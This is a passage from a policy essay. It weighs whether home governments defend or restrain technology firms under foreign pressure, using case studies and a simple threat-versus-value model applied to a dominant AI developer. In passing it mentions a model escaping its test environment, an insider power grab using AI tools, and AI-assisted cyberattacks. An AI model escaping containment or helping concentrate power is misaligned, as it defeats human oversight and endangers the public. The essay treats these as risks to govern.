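Trump has also let some fines go without retaliating. In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android system, nearly five times the fine of July 2026. Trump complained on Twitter but took no action against the EU. In early September 2025 the French privacy authority fined Google €325 million over advertisements in Gmail and the use of cookies. Two days later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, and Trump directed his anger at Brussels. By that December Congress had held a hearing on the issue, where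 witnesses called the European approach fundamentally anti-American, according to Fortune (2025).

Some cases of restraint are also missing, because a firm that talks its government out of a restriction leaves little trace. The case of Nvidia, the American chip maker, did become public. Nvidia lobbied against limits on its sales to China, and in December 2025 Trump said it could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

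### The explanation that survives best

The idea that governments treat the firm as an asset holds up best, provided "asset" means something the government wants to keep under its own control. Such a government will resist foreigners who try to direct the firm, and it will restrain the firm when its plans would put technology, data or decisions beyond the government's reach. This common cause would explain why shielding and restraint so often occur together.

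The most informative cases are those in which the firm and its government wanted different things, which are the cases Krasner would have picked. Didi wanted to stay listed in New York, Manus wanted to be part of Meta, NSO wanted more customers than Israel's shorter list allowed, and Anthropic wanted to keep selling to foreigners. All four had to give way, though Anthropic did so for less than three weeks. If governments mainly cared about their firms' profits, at least some of these disputes should have ended differently.

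Digital taxes fit this explanation worst. They take a little money from American companies and give the foreign government no say over how a search engine works, yet Washington has fought them for seven years. Counting the right to tax a company as a form of control would make the concept so broad that it could explain almost anything after the fact. Nvidia's chip sales also fit poorly, because the government gave up some control over them and took a share of the money.

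The firm's own attitude may matter more than it does in any of the five explanations. Google, Apple, X, Huawei and ByteDance all resisted the foreign demand, and their governments backed them. Didi and Manus were willing to accept foreign rules or foreign owners, and Beijing stopped them. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice and handed over documents before the Commission formally asked, which left American officials with little to defend. The cases fit this pattern, but the second and third groups contain only two firms each.

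The 13 cases in the table are too few to settle the matter, because treating each of the five explanations as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers. The cases are also not independent. Seven concern the United States, five China and one Israel, and most of the American ones fall largely in Trump's second term. An apparent rule about home governments may therefore only describe one president and one ruling party.

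The cases show that none of the five factors decides every outcome, since each has at least one clear counterexample. Ranking the factors would require a list of every foreign penalty above a certain size and how the home government responded to each. European privacy fines would be a good place to start, because regulators usually announce the large ones whether or not anyone in Washington complains.

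## Would foreign pressure on a dominant AI firm bring defence or restraint?

None of the 13 cases involves a dominant AI firm. Anthropic came closest in June 2026, but customers who lost access to Fable could switch to a comparable OpenAI model. Any prediction of how a home government would treat a developer with no real substitute goes beyond the evidence, because such a firm would differ from Google, Huawei or NSO in several ways.

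### How a dominant AI firm would differ

Armies and spies already use the best AI models, whereas no army depends on Google's advertising exchange. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It lists military dependence among four developments that could push Washington towards direct control of a developer. The others are a model with a widely recognised dangerous ability, a big advance that officials learn about too late, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A government that plans operations around a system will want to keep foreigners from interfering with it and to make sure the developer can't withhold it.

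Other countries would also depend on the firm. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) distinguish "producer states", in practice the United States and China, from "dependent states", everyone else to varying degrees. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. A dependent government can't easily threaten to ban the firm, because the ban would cut off its own banks and hospitals. The home government can restore access country by country and ask for something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski say the United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms in its partnership with Washington.

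Dependent countries still have some leverage. Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, points out that the United States needs its allies' chips and chip-making equipment to stay ahead of China. If Washington denied those allies access to the best AI, they could threaten to supply China instead. Davidson concedes that this is far from anything politicians will currently discuss.

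The firm might also threaten its own government's authority. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company could develop advanced cyberweapons and intelligence tools for internal use without the democratic checks that apply to a state. In one hypothetical case, which has not happened in reality, an executive and a few trusted researchers use such a system to gather power for themselves. Beijing halted Ant's share sale over risky loans and a speech criticising regulators. A government that thought a company might one day overrule it would have a much stronger motive to restrain it.

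### Weighing threat against value

In a simple model, the home government restrains the firm if the threat it sees in the firm is greater than the value. The threat comes from accidents, misuse or disobedience. The value includes the firm's military uses, its tax payments and the lead it gives over rival countries.

Foreign pressure can change both. It can raise *V* by making the firm a national cause or by reminding officials that a foreign rival would gain from its losses. It can raise *T* by revealing harm that officials did not know about. If Δ*V* and Δ*T* are the two increases, the government restrains the firm when

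*T* + Δ*T* > *V* + Δ*V*, which is the same as Δ*T* − Δ*V* > *V* − *T*.

Foreign pressure turns a government against a firm it values only if the pressure adds more to the threat the firm poses than to the firm's value, and by enough to close the original gap between the two.

These two examples use invented numbers with no unit, and both start with the same firm. In the first, a foreign regulator fines the firm over its prices, and politicians at home call the fine an insult and a gift to China. In the second, foreign investigators prove that the firm's system broke into hospitals in the firm's home country.

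| | Fine over prices | Proof of attacks on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 60 | 60 |
| Threat before | 40 | 40 |
| Increase in value | 15 | 5 |
| Increase in threat | 5 | 35 |
| Value after | 75 | 65 |
| Threat after | 45 | 75 |
| Response | Defence | Restraint |

The rule oversimplifies by treating defence and restraint as alternatives, although most of the home governments in the earlier cases did both. This matters less if the rule is applied to one activity at a time, such as the firm's prices or its release of a particular model. The rule also leaves out the possibility that a government will do nothing because neither response is worth the trouble.

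A more serious difficulty is that *T* and *V* tend to rise together. Mythos was useful to the National Security Agency because it was skilled at finding software flaws, and the same skill made it dangerous. For a dominant firm, *T* and *V* might both be very large and the gap between them relatively small. Suppose *V* is 600 and *T* is 580. An official who underestimates the value by 5%, or overestimates the threat by 5%, will choose the wrong response. If *V* were 60 and *T* were 40, the same errors would not change the official's choice. Governments could therefore become less predictable as firms become more powerful.

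In September 2026, the Trump administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI while its own team was split over policy (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). If a foreign regulator put pressure on a dominant AI firm, a divided government's trade office might defend the firm while its security agencies quietly sympathised with the regulator.

### A tax or a fine

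A tax or an ordinary fine would probably lead the firm's home government to defend it. Such a measure provides little information about the danger of the firm's systems, so *T* barely changes, and paying money to a foreign treasury is easy to present as an injustice. American administrations of both parties fought digital services taxes even when the sums were small.

A dominant AI firm would need Washington's help less than Google does, because its customers would have no alternative. To keep €100 from each subscription after a 3% tax, it could raise the price to about €103. The foreign country's own businesses would then bear the tax. Washington might therefore defend the firm less forcefully, or the foreign government might drop the tax without being threatened.

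The weakest assumption is that voters would take the firm's side. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of American voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their midterm vote, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. But this evidence is about domestic AI issues, and voters who oppose a local data centre may still object to the EU fining an American firm.

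### A demand for information after an incident

If a foreign regulator asked only for safety information after an accident, the home government would most likely not intervene, as Washington appears not to have done over the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Answering would cost the firm little money, the accident would already have raised *T*, and officials at home might want the same answers.

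This assumes that the answers are safe to share, which is doubtful for a firm with important military customers. A full account of how a model escaped its test environment might show how to attack the version that an intelligence agency uses. Israel seized NSO's files to keep such secrets out of an American court. The United States could classify the relevant documents. According to the Cairo Review, its June 2026 arrangement for voluntary testing before release already keeps the benchmarks secret. Washington might then block the foreign inquiry even if it took the accident seriously and was itself restraining the firm.

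### A joint demand to halt or limit a system

The hardest case is a group of countries demanding that a firm stop developing a system or accept strict limits on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) gives a detailed proposal for a coalition whose members would restrict frontier AI development and some of the research that contributes to it. The coalition would use nonproliferation and enforcement measures against countries that openly refused, and could escalate to disrupting their work in other ways. The restrictions would last until researchers had, for instance, a record over many years of solving the problem of controlling such systems.

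Washington would probably refuse foreign demands for a slowdown, at least at first. Davidson suggests that middle-sized powers make such a demand if the United States is heading for total dominance, but thinks Washington might refuse because a pause would be a great sacrifice if the danger of losing control is low. The administration's position in 2026 also suggests a refusal. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected global governance of AI and told other countries that they did not need to build every part of the technology at home (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). At the time, his own government had barred foreigners from using Fable, which probably weakened his case.

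A demand backed by a threat to withhold chips would also let the firm's defenders present the dispute as a matter of national survival. The government might then take closer control of the firm and continue with the system. The firm would see this as restraint, but the countries that wanted a halt would have gained nothing, and might have pushed the system towards military use and greater secrecy.

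The weakest assumption behind this forecast is that China would keep developing AI. Suppose that half of the firm's value of 60 in the earlier invented example comes from keeping ahead of China. If China credibly stopped too, the value would fall to 30, below the threat of 40, and the home government would have reason to accept a limit even without new evidence of danger. The best way to get a halt may therefore be to reduce what the home government would lose by agreeing to one.

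An agreement between the United States and China to restrain AI is conceivable. Before a planned meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. But in late September Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", which contrasted even with Xi's position, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). An agreement would also need inspections, since each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret.

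### Why the government might restrain the firm

The historical argument for restraint is that states don't leave important weapons in private hands. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) maintains that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every dual-use technology that materially changed the balance of power. Private companies built the telephone networks, for example, and governments later regulated them and required access for security agencies.

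The Cairo Review expects the United States to follow this path in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then adding conditions on who may use a model, and then classified work and priority for the government in a crisis. Outright seizure would come only if those measures failed or a disaster struck. It reasons that a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about who decides, and that a government becomes less willing to accept a company's veto as it comes to need the product.

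Export controls do not always contain a technology, as encryption shows. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export in the 1990s. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely removed the controls by 2000. The best AI models are easier to control while they run only in a few large data centres, but a stolen or published copy would spread just as fast.

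The historical argument also implies that foreign pressure has little effect. If governments always take control of strategic technology, they will restrain the firm whether or not anyone abroad complains. Pressure might bring the decision forward, or delay it by making control look like a concession to other countries.

China would have less need for a dramatic intervention. The Cairo Review points out that Beijing can already steer its AI companies through registration rules, data reviews, state contracts and the allocation of computing power. Beijing also has reason to be careful, because a takeover could drive away the engineers who make a company worth controlling. If a dominant Chinese developer came under foreign pressure, Beijing would probably defend it loudly while supervising it more quietly, much as it did with ByteDance.

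### Why the government might defend it

The first reason to expect defence is the firms' own lobbying. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI telling the US government that US state rules could "undermine [U.S.] national security", and says AI companies present themselves as essential to it. If officials accept that argument against a Californian law, they will find it even more convincing against one from Brussels. In terms of the rule, the firms are working to raise *V*, and every new military contract strengthens their evidence.

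They may also influence how officials judge *T*. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, observes that private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government that relies on a developer to explain the risks of the developer's own systems may underestimate the threat.

Competition with China strengthens the case for expecting defence. A fine on Google does little to help Chinese search engines, but a halt imposed on the leading American AI developer could let a Chinese one catch up within months. Any American president would find it hard to accept such a halt at the request of foreigners.

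But a government that depends on a firm also has a reason to control it. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 despite the company's arguments about national security, so the firms' lobbying alone does not show that they will win.

### Has a protected firm already escaped?

A deeper objection is that a firm able to command its government's protection has already escaped restraint. It is then pointless to ask whether foreign pressure would bring defence or restraint, because foreign governments would be appealing to an authority that the firm controls.

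Governments have restrained their own leading technology firms at short notice. The US Commerce Department cut off Anthropic in June 2026, and Beijing halted Ant's share listing two days before trading was due to start. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government can order a commercial AI model withdrawn at any time, usually without compensation for customers, and that the precedent is unlikely to remain limited to one firm or one administration.

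Another problem with the objection is that a firm can receive a government's protection without being able to command it. The Chinese government defended Huawei because it wanted what Huawei made, and the US government defended Google even while asking a judge to break up part of the company.

But the reply is weaker when the firm is dominant. Washington could switch off Fable for 18 days partly because other models were available. If power companies, banks and the armed forces all relied on one developer, a government might have the legal power to switch off its systems but be unable to bear the consequences. Anthropic's case shows that officials will accept some disruption, including to the National Security Agency, but it doesn't show how much they would accept.

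Foreign governments could accidentally make it harder for Washington to restrain a dominant AI firm. Davidson advises middle-sized powers to host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, and adds that this would improve the companies' bargaining position with their own government. Washington would find it harder to bully a developer with half its computers in allied countries, but it would also find it harder to stop one.

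### Ways of pressing that provoke less defence

A foreign government that wants restraint should try to raise *T* without raising *V* much. Neutral criteria help a little, mainly by helping people in the home government who already want to avoid a fight. A rule that applies to any system with a tested ability to break into networks is easier to defend than one based on a company's size, especially if it also covers developers in China and in the regulator's own country. But the Digital Markets Act does not mention nationality, and Washington still attacked it.

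Joint work with the home country's agencies looks more promising. On 23 July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agencies gave the model 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software and measured how far it got in exploiting them. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

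Washington would find it hard to dismiss a finding like this about an American model as European protectionism, because American officials would have signed it. Needing their signatures would also make the finding harder to obtain. The agencies chose a politically easy case when they tested a Chinese model, and the White House could tell the American agency not to take part in the next test.

Evidence of harm to the home country's citizens should have the most effect. American politicians objected to Britain's order to Apple because it threatened Americans' data, and American states pursued xAI because Grok had digitally undressed Americans. A European regulator investigating an escaped model could therefore start by investigating harm to any American victims and give the US government the evidence before announcing a penalty. Regulators may not like this approach because they would have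 to give up some credit and control over the timing.

Governments are less likely to restrain a leading firm over harm abroad. In late November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). US officials are unlikely to restrict an American company over that attack unless they think an American department could be attacked too.

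### The Manchester Compact

Burnham is trying to build an agreement between states. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree while it chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
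- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries help from the AI Security Institute, which was due to publish draft international standards before the G20's Miami summit in December. The institute had warned him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems.

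Most of the Compact resembles a demand for information, the kind of pressure least likely to make a government defend its firms. The Compact doesn't ask for money, name a company, set out penalties or call for a halt. However, Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control could justify a halt if a developer could not show that it had control.

The developers may not resist, either. On 17 June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition to set rules and standards for AI, though they wanted the United States to lead it (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026)).

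The American government is the main obstacle to the Compact. In September the White House said it would ask the G20 not to create any new bodies to govern AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Canada planned to argue for more attention to safety. The Compact might avoid the American objection because it could rely on existing national institutes instead of a new international one. The G20 can't force anyone to comply, so its members could sign and do little. Stan argues that G20 wording still matters because national regulators cite it when they act.

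Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, says Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did with the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis, when Brown brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation. By 2009 the banks had already cost their own governments enormous sums, so those governments knew that *T* was high without a foreign prime minister telling them. AI has produced alarming incidents, but Burnham has no comparable disaster to point to.

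Time is also short, as Burnham will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027, almost a year after he proposed the Compact (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). An agreement on reporting and testing by then would be useful even without Washington's full support, because developers that sell everywhere might follow one set of rules. But it would leave open what to do if an American firm refused to comply and the US government backed it.

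### What the midterms may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a law early in the year that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign it. Hashim says nothing is certain with him, but the election defeat and the industry's softer lobbying might persuade him to sign.

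On Hashim's early count, Democrats could hold as many as 56 of 100 Senate seats and 261 of 435 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House, which is a lot even after a bad election for Republicans.

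Congress can also act without Trump through investigations, spending negotiations and its power to block nominees, as Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Hearings could raise *T* by making developers explain their accidents in public under oath. Foreign regulators could then use that testimony without fighting for documents.

The president, however, still has most of the tools for shielding firms. He can direct USTR to open a Section 301 case, and his officials can bar a regulator from the country or refuse to help a foreign prosecutor. The election has therefore made restraint more likely, but it has not made defence much less likely. Foreign governments cannot count on Democrats to oppose defending the firm, since Democrats also fought digital taxes and Britain's order to Apple.

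A federal testing law would give Britain and the EU an American agency to work with, and make it harder for Washington to call British and EU tests an attack on American innovation. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress could bring closer ties to Europe. But Washington could also use an American approval to reject further questions from Brussels, on the grounds that its own experts had already passed the model. Whether that happens may depend on details Congress has yet to write, such as whether the American agency can share its test results with allies.
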